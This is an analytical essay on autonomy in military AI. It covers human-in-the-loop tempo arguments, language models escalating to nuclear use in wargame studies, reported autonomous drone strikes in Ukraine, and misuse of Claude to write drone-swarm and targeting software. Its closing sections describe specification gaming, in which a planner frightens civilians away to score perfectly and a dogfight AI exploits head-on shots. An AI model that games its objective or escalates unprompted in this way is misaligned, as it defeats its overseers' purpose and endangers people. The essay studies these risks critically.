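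In the final essay, *Beyond Belief*, Hill and Gerras (2024) quote Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force: "If the human is in the loop, you will lose." Kendall thought people could still supervise but not intervene. Hill and Gerras also expect rivals to go ahead whatever the United States does. Russia and China have shrinking working-age populations, and authoritarian governments may prefer machines to soldiers who could turn against them.

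They propose that armed forces deploy such systems only after demanding tests in simulated battles, in which the AI would have to beat the best human experts. They also call for a new kind of arms control, but they think the United States must have the weapons to have any influence over it.

Hill and Gerras are probably right that human approval can become a formality. Their main example is Lavender, an AI system that Israel has reportedly used to select bombing targets in Gaza. One user described spending 20 seconds on each target and having "zero added value as a human". Another said 36,000 more targets were always waiting.

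However, Lavender is an awkward example of fast-moving combat, because the system that supplied the targets also created the backlog. No incoming missile forced officers to approve a target in 20 seconds. Spending ten minutes on each of the 36,000 targets would have taken 6,000 hours, which a staff of 75 could complete in ten eight-hour days. The delay would have had a military drawback, because some targets would have moved in the meantime. But commanders could choose between more staff, fewer strikes and shorter checks, while a ship's crew facing an incoming missile does not have that choice.

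The argument that humans are a bottleneck is also mainly about permission. It implies that a machine may need to act without approval for each step, but a scripted machine can do that. Hill and Gerras's case for a machine that chooses its own method depends on their further claim that combat is becoming too complex for procedures that people set in advance.

### Decisions that take longer than seconds

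Above the level of individual weapons, a few seconds rarely affect the outcome. In the 2003 strike in Baghdad, most of the hour had passed before the bomber changed course. Faster staff work might have saved half an hour, which could matter if the target was about to leave. Whether a computer chose the bomber in one second or twenty would have made almost no difference.

The time saved by automating decisions depends on how much of an operation is spent making them. If an operation involves 30 minutes of flying to the target and 10 minutes of decision-making, software that decides ten times faster cuts the total from 40 minutes to 31, or by about 23%.

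In a campaign, the slow parts may be moving fuel, repairing aircraft or getting allies to agree. AI could still help by producing more plans to compare, or by working through the night without getting tired, as Air & Space Forces Magazine suggested in 2014. Those benefits come from planning with less effort, though, and they leave people time to examine the results.

In a political crisis, a slower pace can be an advantage. The recorded meetings of President Kennedy's advisers during the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 total 43 hours, according to *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026). The advisers used that time to consider alternatives to an air strike, and the Soviet leadership had time to reconsider. A system that reached its best option in the first minute would have left no time for either.

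Defenders of the tempo argument can reply that small delays add up. Hill and Gerras expect each late decision to make the next one more out of date, particularly when hundreds of machines depend on each other. This is plausible for a swarm in contact with the enemy, but it is a poor reason to rush the decision to send the swarm.

### Mistakes at machine speed

A faster system also makes mistakes faster. Suppose people approve six strikes an hour and 1% of the strikes hit the wrong target, which is about one mistake every 17 hours. A machine with the same error rate that strikes every 30 seconds makes 1.2 mistakes an hour. Its error rate would have to be one-twentieth as high for it to make as few mistakes per hour as people do.

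If a machine makes two strikes a minute, a supervisor who needs five minutes to notice a fault and stop it will be too late to prevent ten strikes. If 40 machines run the same software and share the fault, the total will be 400. Human mistakes are usually less uniform, since 40 tired officers are unlikely to misread the same picture in the same way at once.

Hill and Gerras rely on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that accidents are normal in complex systems whose parts depend closely on each other, because a small error spreads before anyone understands it. They use his argument to warn against human shortcuts, but it applies at least as well to software that passes its results directly to other software.

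The danger is greater when two automated forces react to each other. Suppose each side answers an attack with 20% more force than it received, and each reply takes 10 seconds. After 30 replies, or five minutes, the attacks are about 237 times as strong as the first. If each side answers with 20% less force, the exchange dies out. The escalation therefore comes from how each side responds rather than from speed, but speed determines whether a person has time to change that response. If people took ten minutes to approve each reply, neither side would have replied in the first five minutes.

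Some writers call the extreme case a "flash war", by analogy with the sudden stock market crashes that trading programs can cause. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* lists flash wars among the risks that people associate with military AI, along with planners who rely on recommendations they cannot examine.

Each side's speed also pushes the other to act faster. Imagine two countries that both require human approval, which gives each of them ten minutes to respond to an attack by the other. If one automates its forces, the other has only one minute. If both automate, each has one minute and neither gains an advantage. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does better by automating, whatever the other does, but both would be safer if neither did.

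Hill and Gerras use the same logic to argue that America's rivals will develop these systems and that America should lead. A Chinese or Russian officer could use their essay to argue that China or Russia should lead. A single country would find this logic hard to reject on its own, which is why arms control matters to their argument. If both sides agreed to keep human approval for certain weapons, and could verify compliance, neither would need to hurry. Verification would be difficult because a software update could remove the approval step without visibly changing the weapon.

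### A wargame with autonomous forces

No two countries have fought a war in which both sides relied mainly on autonomous forces, so researchers study the danger of escalation in wargames. A wargame is an exercise in which players make decisions for opposing sides in an invented conflict.

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), a report by the American research organisation RAND, includes a wargame in which players commanded forces with AI and autonomous systems. The speed of those systems led to escalation the players had not intended. This is the most direct evidence for the worry about tempo among the wargame studies here, but it comes from a single exploratory game.

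To show resolve, the players also changed how independently their systems could act, much as a government might put its forces on alert. An opponent may take a threat more seriously if people have given up some of their power to call it off. That is a reason to delegate even when nobody is short of time, but a dangerous one, because the signal works by making the threatened action harder to stop.

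RAND concluded that machines would probably be worse than people at understanding deterrence signals, especially attempts to calm a conflict down. A ship's crew may turn away to avoid a fight, but a system trained to spot weakness could treat the turn as a chance to attack.

### Language models as national leaders

Later studies put language models in charge of simulated countries. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known early example. In each simulation, a single model controlled eight fictional nations for 14 turns, each representing a day. On every turn, each nation could send messages and take up to three of 27 actions, from trade talks to a nuclear attack. The researchers tested five models in three scenarios and ran each combination ten times, for 150 simulations.

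The researchers gave each action a score. Calming actions scored −2, neutral ones 0, posturing 4, non-violent escalation 12, violence 28 and nuclear attack 60. All five models escalated at first, and none showed a significant decline in any scenario. In the scenario that began without a conflict, GPT-3.5's average score rose from 10.15 to 26.02. In some runs, the score rose by more than half in a single turn, and the researchers found no pattern they could use to predict these jumps.

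Nuclear attacks were rare. They made up 0.21% of GPT-3.5's actions in that scenario, and GPT-4 and Claude 2 never chose one. A version of GPT-4 without the usual safety training chose them about 7% of the time. Rivera and colleagues called their work an illustrative proof of concept, and most of the increases between the start and end of the simulations were not statistically significant. The models are also far behind current ones, so the study is now mainly of historical interest.

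Kenneth Payne, of King's College London, used newer models and a more detailed game. Two leaders of nuclear-armed powers chose their moves simultaneously from a ladder of 30 options, from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Before each move, a model assessed the situation, predicted what its opponent would do, and announced an intention that it did not have to honour. To represent accidents, the simulation had a small chance of replacing a chosen action with a more aggressive one. Only the side whose action was replaced knew it was an accident.

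GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games totalling 329 turns. In 95% of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are smaller and meant for the battlefield. The table shows the share of each model's games in which it reached a given level.

| | Tactical nuclear use or higher | Threat of a strategic strike or higher | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
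| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars began when accidents raised an already extreme choice to the highest level of escalation. Accidents occurred in 86% of the games. No model ever chose any of the eight options that made a concession. Opponents de-escalated only 25% of the time after a nuclear-level move.

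### The effect of a deadline

GPT-5.2's results seem the most relevant to tempo. In the nine games without a deadline, it used tactical nuclear weapons in one in six of its appearances and lost every game against another model. In the twelve games with a deadline, it used them in every appearance and won 75% of its games against other models. Payne concludes that a model can look restrained in one setting and become dangerous when time is short.

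This is a serious warning for anyone who tests a model only in relaxed conditions, but it does not show that the deadline caused the change. Each deadline was part of a particular scenario, such as a regime fighting for survival, so the story changed along with the time limit. Payne acknowledges this, but thinks the models' behaviour was consistent enough across scenarios to make the deadline the likelier cause.

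The deadlines also differed from time pressure in combat. They limited the number of turns, but the models could still reason at length before each one. A player that is behind on the last turn has little to lose by gambling, because the opponent cannot retaliate as it could in a real war. The result may therefore reflect how the game ended more than how models make fast decisions.

### Why newer studies disagree

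Dustin League and William Dawson of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory expected their AI players to escalate in the same way (*Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, 2026). Two nuclear-armed states, Red and Blue, had a long-running border dispute. In the first version, the players set their own aims and avoided war, although there were nuclear demonstrations. In the second, Red had new tactical nuclear weapons, and the players again avoided war. In the third, the researchers gave Red an explicit objective, to resolve the dispute on its own terms, and the players used nuclear weapons.

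In League and Dawson's account, Red's objective rewarded winning the dispute but included no penalty for nuclear war. An officer who gives a goal-specified autonomous system a similar objective without suitable constraints may be encouraging escalation, even if the model has no particular tendency to escalate.

The evidence is thin, though, with only three versions and a few runs of each. The players also wrote their moves freely instead of picking from a menu, another difference from Payne's game. League and Dawson say they cannot tell which difference mattered.

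The largest recent study, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026), tested models on single decisions instead of whole simulated wars. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues wrote 151 scenarios, varied the countries and wording to make 9,514 prompts, and put each prompt to eight models five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, the models chose between no escalation and the threat or use of conventional or nuclear force. Each model chose to use nuclear force in less than 2% of answers, but threatened to use it in 8% to 22%.

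The models were also inconsistent. All five answers to the same escalation prompt agreed only 43% of the time, and a model mixed nuclear and non-nuclear choices in 24% of cases. The models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31% of answers when they advised North Korea, compared with 10% when they advised the United States, though some of that difference may reflect the countries' real policies.

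Adding sentences about a threat to the state's survival and a possible strategic nuclear strike raised the rate significantly for three of the eight models, by 4 to 8 percentage points. Payne found a much larger effect with deadlines.

A rate of under 2% looks incompatible with nuclear use in 95% of games, but the two figures count different things. Payne's games lasted almost 16 turns on average, with two players choosing on each turn, so a typical game contained about 31 choices. If each choice had an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, the chance of at least one in a game would be

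1 − 0.98³¹ ≈ 47%

To reach 95%, the chance per decision would have to be about 9%, so the length of the games explains only part of the gap. The rest could come from the different models, the rules for winning, or the way each side's escalation provoked the other. A model that behaves well in 98% of single decisions could still be a poor choice to run a long crisis.

### What simulated wars can show

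These games are most useful for comparisons within the same set-up. If one model escalates more than another under identical rules, or the same model behaves differently when researchers alter its objective, people should investigate the difference before using the model. The absolute rates are much less informative, because they depend on the menu of actions, the scoring and the story. When Jensen and colleagues added "none of the above" to a sample of their escalation questions, the models chose it 19% of the time.

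Running a game more times doesn't remove its biases. In one set of Napoleonic games run by League and Dawson, the AI players always had France invade Russia in 1812, whatever had happened earlier. The model may simply have been repeating history, so the result could be unreliable even if a hundred games produced the same invasion.

The model that determines what happens next can add its own bias. In the simulations by Rivera and colleagues, GPT-3.5 summarised the consequences of every turn, whichever model was playing. If a summary makes a modest move sound outrageous, the players will respond to that description. Matlin (2026), in *Position*, calls this escalation through adjudication. Matlin argues that armed forces should use open-ended games to find faults in AI advisers, but should not base plans or policy on them without a safety case that others can audit.

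Neither Payne nor Jensen and colleagues had people play the same scenarios, which would have been a useful comparison. Payne cites an earlier US–China crisis game in which language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts. Human games also have limits. Heath (2023), in *Wargames Can't Tell Us How to Deter a Chinese Attack on Taiwan*, warns against using a game designed to study combat to answer questions about deterrence or escalation.

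The language-model studies also leave the central claim about tempo largely untested. The models played national leaders who had as long as they needed for each decision, whereas the feared flash wars would involve weapons that react to each other in seconds. League and Dawson propose a few hundred runs of one scenario with one fixed model, varying only whether the game sets the players' objectives and whether the players choose from a menu. The experiment could also vary how many moves the machines make before a person can step in. If escalation rose with that number while everything else stayed the same, that would be much better evidence that speed itself is dangerous.

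## What armed forces have let machines decide so far

In real wars, armed forces have let machines make much smaller decisions than in wargames, where a language model can be put in charge of a whole country. A person usually still picks the target. The main exceptions are a few kinds of drone in the war between Russia and Ukraine, which reportedly chose what to hit while out of contact with any operator. Those drones were allowed to kill but had little choice about how to do it. Test aircraft and planning software have had more freedom to choose their methods, though they have been allowed to do less.

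The evidence is uneven, partly because companies and governments announce far more systems than they demonstrate, and use fewer still. The Russian drone maker Kronshtadt has promoted swarm software since 2021. An operator would pick the targets, and the software would divide the work among the drones and reassign it in flight. One planned aircraft, the Grom, was supposed to lead up to ten smaller drones. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* found no public evidence that anyone has fielded this software, and members of the Ukrainian military could not confirm its use. Russia often sends half-finished systems into battle, so CSIS takes the lack of sightings as a strong sign that the swarm is still only a concept.

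### The test near Bakhmut

In June 2026 Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who runs the Ukrainian drone maker Aero Center, disclosed that ten autonomous drones had killed Russian soldiers in a test about two years earlier. According to SOFX, a military news site, the drones flew several kilometres to a set area near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar, then switched to what Kokhanovskyy called "Terminator mode", in which onboard software found and attacked targets. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) adds that the drones cut their communications link. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) reports that at least two soldiers died.

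People chose the area and the time of launch, and the software chose whom to attack. Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* quotes Kokhanovskyy as saying, "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead." If he described the order accurately, the area was the main constraint, and the safety of anyone else nearby depended on whoever drew the area's boundary.

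Kokhanovskyy is the only source for all of this, and a drone maker has an obvious reason to make drones sound formidable. But the claim is odd as advertising, because it conflicts with the Ukrainian government's official position that it does not field systems that can select and engage targets without a person. Small Wars Journal considers it unlikely that Kyiv will ever confirm the test.

The date is also uncertain. Small Wars Journal puts the test around the middle of 2024, while SOFX places it during a Ukrainian counteroffensive. Ukraine's best-known counteroffensive around Bakhmut was in the summer of 2023.

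Such a test is still plausible. Mykhailo Fedorov, a former Ukrainian defence minister, has said that Ukraine's forces are testing systems in Crimea that select targets independently. But Kokhanovskyy called the Bakhmut flight a one-time test, and it was not typical of how Ukraine uses AI. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* found that Ukrainian AI mostly helps recognise targets, track them and navigate. These systems may work without direct human control, but they don't usually find, select and attack a target on their own.

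### Russia's V2U

The V2U is a small Russian attack drone. Ukrainian military intelligence claims that it can "autonomously search for and select targets using artificial intelligence", according to Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025). The drone carries a small Nvidia computer on a Chinese circuit board. A laser sensor points at the ground, possibly so that the drone can navigate without satellites by comparing the shape of the terrain with a stored map. Russia has reportedly sent V2Us out in groups of two to about six.

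CSIS judges that the V2U drone is "likely" fully autonomous and that Russia has used it in combat. Ukrainian specialists who took captured V2Us apart found none of the radio parts that an operator would need to control them. The drones also carry visual markings that seem to help them recognise each other and coordinate. People decide where to send the drones, and the software picks the target. According to CSIS, Russia has continued to use and modify the V2U despite civilian casualties.

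This evidence is better than the evidence for the Bakhmut test because investigators had several drones to examine. It comes mostly from Ukraine, though, and it is easy to read too much into some of it. A missing radio shows that nobody was steering the drone, but it could have been flying to coordinates that someone entered before launch. A drone may also need a camera and a powerful computer just to navigate, so finding them doesn't prove that it selects targets. The V2U's behavior over the battlefield is stronger evidence of target selection, and CSIS checked it against interviews with Ukrainian personnel and foreign experts.

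The Lancet, a more common Russian attack drone, shows why people should be careful with such judgements. A separate reconnaissance aircraft finds possible targets, people at a ground station choose one, and the Lancet receives the target's position and picture. A Lancet operator told an interviewer that operators can switch on a feature called "Ira" in the last moments to refine the aim. The manufacturer has also credited Lancets with hitting fast Ukrainian sea drones. Ukrainian technical specialists who discussed the footage with CSIS thought the flight path looked more like a person steering than software.

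### The strike in Zaporizhzhia

On July 6, 2026, Russian drones attacked a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, and one of them killed three civilians. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarises a New York Times investigation of the attack. Ukrainian investigators believe that an operator programmed the drone to fly towards the petrol station and, on arrival, pick its final target, such as a propane tank, from the types of object its software had learned to recognise.

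The investigators examined the wreckage of this drone and others of the same type, called Molniya. The drones had video cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator, and none of the six or so in the group was transmitting. They carried Nvidia computers that cost a few hundred dollars each. Nvidia does not sell these computers in Russia, but they are sold there on resale markets, according to Ruberry (2026), in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*. The computer from the drone that struck the city was not encrypted, so the investigators could see the terrain pictures it used for navigation and read its code. They say the code showed what kinds of target it had been trained to attack.

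The code is the most important part of this evidence, because everything else would also fit a drone that found its own way to a point chosen by a person. Digi.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* reports that Kateryna Bondar, an AI researcher at CSIS, called the Nvidia chips the best evidence that Russia is experimenting with AI. That is a much weaker claim than that AI chose the target in this attack. Reporters photographed the wreckage of two similar drones, but the published article does not show the one that killed the three civilians, so the account of its software depends on officials from one side of the war.

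The deaths may have had little to do with target selection. According to Digi.no, the drone was heading for the petrol station when it crashed into a wall. Castellanos-Jankiewicz writes that it failed to clear a building and exploded near sheltering civilians. On these accounts, the software did not pick out three people and attack them. A drone with a fixed target and the same navigation fault could have killed them too. People, not the software, decided to send explosives to a petrol station in a city.

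Meduza reports no known deaths from Ukraine's own tests in Crimea, and that Russia has been testing autonomous drones in Zaporizhzhia since May. Until then, both armies had used machine vision on a large scale only to lock onto a target that an operator had already chosen.

Another Russian project became public in September 2026, when the AI company Anthropic published *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*. A small group of developers, probably freelancers, had used Anthropic's Claude models to write software for a swarm of exploding drones. They designed the swarm to select targets, including a category called "person", and to detonate without human approval. A small language model on each drone would determine whether it attacked, observed or returned to base.

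The developers began in mid-May 2026. They tested the swarm in simulation and loaded some of the code onto real circuit boards, but Anthropic does not report that the swarm ever flew. They claimed that Russia's defence ministry funded them, which Anthropic could not verify. Anthropic does not connect the project with the Zaporizhzhia strike, so the strike is not evidence that this software has been used.

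### Did these weapons choose a method or only a target?

The table below compares the decisions in each case, assuming that the reports are accurate.

| | People set | The machine chose | Fixed in advance | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bakhmut drones | The area and time | Whom to attack | Search, then attack | One drone maker's account |
| V2U | Where to send it | What to attack, and perhaps how to keep its place in the group | Types of target | Wreckage and observed behaviour, mostly from Ukraine |
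| Zaporizhzhia drone | The petrol station | Which object there to hit | Course and types of target | Wreckage and code, examined by Ukraine |
| Lancet | The target | Corrections in the final approach | Everything else | Operator's account and CSIS's analysis |

The first three weapons chose targets but show little sign of having chosen methods. Each flew to a place people had set, looked for something it had learned to recognise and flew into it. In the Defense Science Board's terms, they selected without composing. They resemble LOCAAS, a target-hunting weapon the Pentagon never fielded. The main change since then is that the computer for such a weapon now costs a few hundred dollars.

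The drones make some choices about how to steer on their way to the target. According to Long War Journal, Russia has started training the V2U to dodge the small drones that Ukraine sends up to intercept it. Like a homing missile's steering, these choices help a drone reach its target but don't change the plan of attack.

Coordination would be a bigger step. Suppose ten drones arrive over ten vehicles, every drone hits what it aims at, and each picks a vehicle at random without knowing the others' choices. Any given vehicle escapes with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, so the drones hit between six and seven vehicles on average and waste the rest of their attacks. If they divide the vehicles among themselves, they hit all ten. A group that does this has chosen part of its method, although a simple rule might be enough to achieve it ("take the nearest vehicle that nobody else has marked").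 The V2U's markings may be a step in this direction. The published accounts of Bakhmut establish only that ten drones attacked, which they could have done without coordinating.

The software that Anthropic found would have used a language model to choose whether each drone attacked, watched or returned home. The model would still have been choosing from a short list that people wrote.

The choice of target is still the most serious decision a weapon can make. A machine can kill the wrong person with very little freedom of method, as land mines have long done. But a drone that can only search and dive has hardly any of the safety problems of inventive planning, such as pursuing an unwelcome sub-goal. It is more likely to fail because it recognises targets poorly, navigates poorly or is sent to a badly chosen area.

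### The X-62A and the uncrewed fighters

Air combat gives software many more ways to reach an objective. A fighter can turn, climb, dive, speed up or slow down at any moment, and the best choice depends on what the opponent does.

The X-62A is an F-16 fighter that the US Air Force has modified so that different software can fly it. After simulated dogfights in 2020, DARPA and the Air Force installed AI pilots on the real aircraft. According to DARPA, the X-62A made 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023. In September 2023 it flew against an F-16 in the first in-air dogfights between an AI-controlled jet and one flown by a human. The tests began with defensive manoeuvres and progressed to nose-to-nose passes.

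Engineers set the objective, to get into a position to shoot, and the rules the aircraft had to follow. The AI chose the manoeuvres, using tactics it had learned in training. There was no live ammunition. Two safety pilots on board could switch the AI off, but DARPA reported that they never had to during the dogfights.

The aircraft passed within 2,000 feet of each other at up to 1,200 miles per hour, fast enough to cover that distance in just over a second. A safety pilot would have had to anticipate trouble rather than react to it, so the rules on how close the aircraft could come probably mattered as much as the switch.

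This is good evidence that learned software can fly a real fighter through close combat and keep to safety rules. DARPA and the Air Force named the aircraft, gave the dates and released video, which is far more than anyone has for Bakhmut. But they did not publish who won, so outsiders can't tell how well the AI fought. The team also changed more than 100,000 lines of flight software over the 21 flights, so these were development flights rather than repeated trials of a finished system.

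The Air Force's next uncrewed fighters, which it calls Collaborative Combat Aircraft, are meant to accompany crewed aircraft. The two designs now flying are Anduril's FQ-44 and General Atomics' YFQ-42A.

In October 2026 the US Air Force announced that an F-22 fighter pilot had controlled an FQ-44 drone in flight. It was the first time a pilot had done this from an F-22's cockpit, according to Trevithick (2026), *F-22 Pilot Controls FQ-44 Fighter Drone From The Cockpit*. The pilot gave "high-level directives" as an airborne "quarterback", according to Stassis (2026), *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight*.

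A high-level directive could be "go to this point" or "keep enemy fighters away from that tanker", and the second leaves much more to the software. In American football, the quarterback usually calls a play that the team has rehearsed, and an aircraft directed in this way would select from a list of prepared manoeuvres. An aircraft that works out its own way to protect the tanker would need goal-specified autonomy. The October flight is good evidence that a pilot can direct the aircraft from another cockpit, but weaker evidence about how much the aircraft decides.

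The YFQ-42A has launched an AIM-120, a standard American air-to-air missile, from its internal weapons bay over the Mojave Desert, Stassis (2026) reported on December 1 in *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition*. The target was digital rather than physical. The test showed that the aircraft can carry and release the weapon, but not that its software can decide when to fire, and the programme is not supposed to give it that decision. Small Wars Journal describes the Air Force's approach as adding autonomy in sensing and coordination while people keep the final decision to use force.

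Single flights like these also leave out most of what makes air combat confusing, such as many aircraft, a busy radio and people who change their minds. Trevithick (2026) reported in September, in *USAF's Fighter Drones To Make Debut In A Large Scale Exercise*, that the aircraft would join crewed aircraft in their first large exercise, Emerald Flag. Aviation Week's *USAF Autonomous Fighters Undergoing Biggest Test Yet* reports that four of them are taking part in their largest evaluations so far. None of these events involves actual combat.

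### Software that writes the plan

Planning software may have the widest choice of method, although it doesn't fly or fire anything. A drone over a petrol station chooses among a few tanks, while a program that plans an air campaign may choose the targets, their order, the aircraft and the weapons. There are 12!, or about 479 million, ways to order just twelve targets.

In the same investigation that found the Russian swarm, Anthropic discovered that someone in China had used Claude to build about 16 software modules for planning attacks on air defences. The software took in data on an opponent's radars, missile sites, command posts and communications. It worked out what the radars could detect and how well jamming would work, then ranked which targets to suppress first. It also chose the best way to assign jamming flights over a campaign of several days. Partway through the project, the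 developer changed the default scenario to twelve targets in Taiwan, including air bases and a command bunker.

The developer set the scenario and the measures of a target's value and vulnerability, and the software chose the priorities and assigned the flights. How much of its method the software chose depends on how it made those decisions. A program that scores every target and sorts the list follows a simple rule that an officer could check with a calculator. Assigning flights over several days is closer to what the river planner does, because sending a jammer to one site on Monday affects what is left for the other sites.

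Anthropic judges that the developer was a defence researcher with links to institutions including the Chinese army's Academy of Military Sciences. Anthropic could see the software being written through twelve versions, which is unusually direct evidence for a Chinese military project. This does not show that China's armed forces have adopted the software or used it to plan a real operation. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the developer had also connected the software to another language model on an internal network, so the work may well have continued. The drone-planning agent from China's National University of Defense Technology also ran only in simulation.

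American plans go further. The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 includes Agent Network, a project to develop AI agents for managing battles, from planning campaigns to carrying out the kill chain. These agents would combine a wide choice of method with a direct connection to the use of force, which have been separate in the weapons used in Ukraine. Whether they do so in practice depends on where people have to approve the agents' work.

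In the same month the Pentagon offered $100 million in prizes for an "orchestrator", software that turns plain-language orders into tasks for groups of uncrewed vehicles. Commanders would state the effects they want, along with constraints, timing and priorities, instead of programming each vehicle. This nearly matches the definition of goal-specified autonomy. The outcome would depend on how well the software interprets the order, including any limits the order leaves unstated.

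A buyer that offers a prize does not yet have what it wants. A winning entry would show that the software works under the contest's conditions, but not how it performs when the enemy is jamming half the vehicles and the order is an hour old.

Britain's plans are at a similar stage. Its Strategic Defence Review of 2025 promised a "digital targeting web" by 2027, at a cost of more than £1 billion, to connect sensors with weapons across the armed forces. In the government's example, a sensor on a ship or in space identifies a threat, and then an F-35 fighter, a drone or a cyber attack disables it. Officers still choose among these methods if the web only carries information to them. But if it recommends the weapon and they nearly always agree, much of the choice has passed to the software, even though the rules still require a person's approval.

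Unlike these larger schemes, AI that supports targeting is already in use. Small Wars Journal mentions its use in Ukraine and in the Iran war of 2026. In the American version, the AI may help to detect, identify and prioritize targets, while a person decides whether to attack. Setting priorities is a modest part of planning, but it determines which targets the person reviews first and, when there are too many to review, which ones nobody reviews.

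### A command for autonomous warfare

The United States is also reorganising its forces around uncrewed systems. On September 30, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, led by a four-star officer, to speed up the adoption of drones and robots by all the armed services. *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the command does not exist yet, and that the Pentagon plans to ask Congress for the necessary legislation and aims to establish it by October 1, 2027. A team called Project Agincourt is preparing for the command's creation.

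*Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a November 30 memo in which Project Agincourt's leaders set nearer deadlines. The leaders are to discuss the command's powers with Congress by the end of December and send President Trump a nominee for commander by January 7, 2027. If Congress does not pass a law in time, the defense secretary can delegate existing powers, according to the memo.

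The command's approved mission is mostly about numbers and cost, despite its name. It is to "rapidly build and sustain scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities" and to win "the cost exchange", which means destroying expensive weapons with cheaper ones. Remotely piloted drones could satisfy that wording just as well as drones that plan their own attacks.

The command may still give vehicles more independence because of the number of operators it would otherwise need. At four vehicles per operator, a hundred thousand vehicles would need 25,000 operators on duty at once, and several times as many to cover a whole day. The command could train those people, and the Pentagon is already creating new career paths in robotics. The command could also buy vehicles that need less attention, but someone would then have to decide which choices the vehicles may make. For weapons, that decision still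 falls under the Pentagon's directive on autonomy, which does not cover planning software.

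## When the machine meets the objective in a way nobody wanted

The attack drones in Ukraine have little freedom to choose their methods. Planning software and AI agents have much more, and they can find methods their designers never considered. Some of these methods meet the stated objective but defeat its purpose, which is called specification gaming. This can happen without a malfunction, when the machine pursues its objective exactly as written and the objective leaves out something people care about.

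### Watching a river by emptying it

Suppose the officer at the river wants to know who crosses at night, and gives the planner the objective of minimising undetected crossings. On a typical night 40 groups try to cross, most of them civilians. If the drones watch from a distance, they detect 36 groups and miss 4. If they fly low over the water, they frighten everyone away, and the number of undetected crossings falls to zero. The planner therefore chooses the low flight.

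The officer gets a perfect score but receives no intelligence, and families can't reach the market on the other side or escape the fighting.

The obvious repair is to put a price on frightening people. If M is the number of undetected crossings, D is the number of crossings the drones deter, and λ is the penalty for each deterred crossing, the planner minimises

L = M + λD

Watching from a distance scores 4, and flying low scores 40λ. The lower score wins, so watching from a distance wins if λ is above 0.1. Suppose the officer picks 0.2 to be safe. Flying low then scores 8.

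The planner can still consider plans the officer never thought of. Suppose mist covers the river for part of the night, and ten groups cross during that time, including three of the four that the drones miss from a distance. The drones could keep their distance while the air is clear and fly low only in the mist.

| Plan | Missed | Deterred | Score with no penalty | Score with λ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
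| Watch from a distance | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Fly low all night | 0 | 40 | 0 | 8 |
| Fly low only in the mist | 1 | 10 | 1 | 3 |

The mist plan beats the distant watch until the penalty rises above 0.3.

The drones also have to count the people they deter. If 30 of the 40 groups turn back when they hear the engines, before any camera detects them, the software counts only 10. Flying low all night then scores 2 and wins again. The planner now scores better if it frightens people sooner, because those who turn back far from the river don't count against its score.

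The machine could also leave the civilians alone and report a crossing every minute until dawn. No crossing would go undetected, but the officer would have hundreds of false alarms to check. A penalty for false alarms would fix that. The officer could then add terms for battery use and for revealing the drones to the enemy, but each new term closes only a gap that somebody has noticed.

### Why a better search finds more loopholes

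The same thing can happen with any objective. As before, V(p) is the score that plan p earns. Let H(p) be the harm it does that the objective omits. People want the plan with the highest value of

U(p) = V(p) − H(p)

but the machine looks for the highest V(p). It has no reason to seek harm and no reason to avoid it, so it will accept any amount of H for the smallest gain in V. With the officer's original objective, the planner would frighten away all 40 groups to avoid missing one.

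A planner that searches more thoroughly is more likely to find a loophole in its objective. Suppose one plan in a hundred exploits a loophole and scores better than every plan that doesn't. A planner that examines ten plans at random has about a 10% chance of finding a loophole, while one that examines 500 has about a 99% chance. A weak planner may therefore pass its tests with a faulty objective, and the fault may appear only after someone installs a better planner.

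### Head-on attacks in simulated dogfights

Air combat offers a milder example. In August 2020 DARPA held the last round of a contest between AI pilots flying simulated F-16s armed only with guns. The winning program, from the small company Heron Systems, then beat an experienced Air Force pilot 5–0. It scored many of its hits by flying almost straight at its opponent and firing just before the two aircraft passed.

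US Air Force training rules forbid head-on gun attacks because the aircraft might collide, and they generally require pilots to stay at least 500 feet apart. The simulated gun worked at ranges from about 3,000 feet down to 500. Two jets closing at a combined 500 metres per second cross that zone in a second and a half, and are then 0.3 seconds from a collision.

The program's task was to shoot down the other aircraft. The training rules were not part of that task, so the program did not disobey anyone, and a simulated collision destroyed nothing of value. The program also received perfect information about its opponent's position, which made such a brief shot easier to aim.

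Whether this counts as specification gaming depends on what the Air Force wanted. The ban on head-on shots applies to training, and in a real war such a shot might be a good tactic. But a program that learned to fight with no penalty for collisions would be a poor choice for a training flight against a human pilot. For the later X-62A flights, engineers gave the AI safety rules as well as the objective of beating an opponent.

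### Colonel Hamilton's drone

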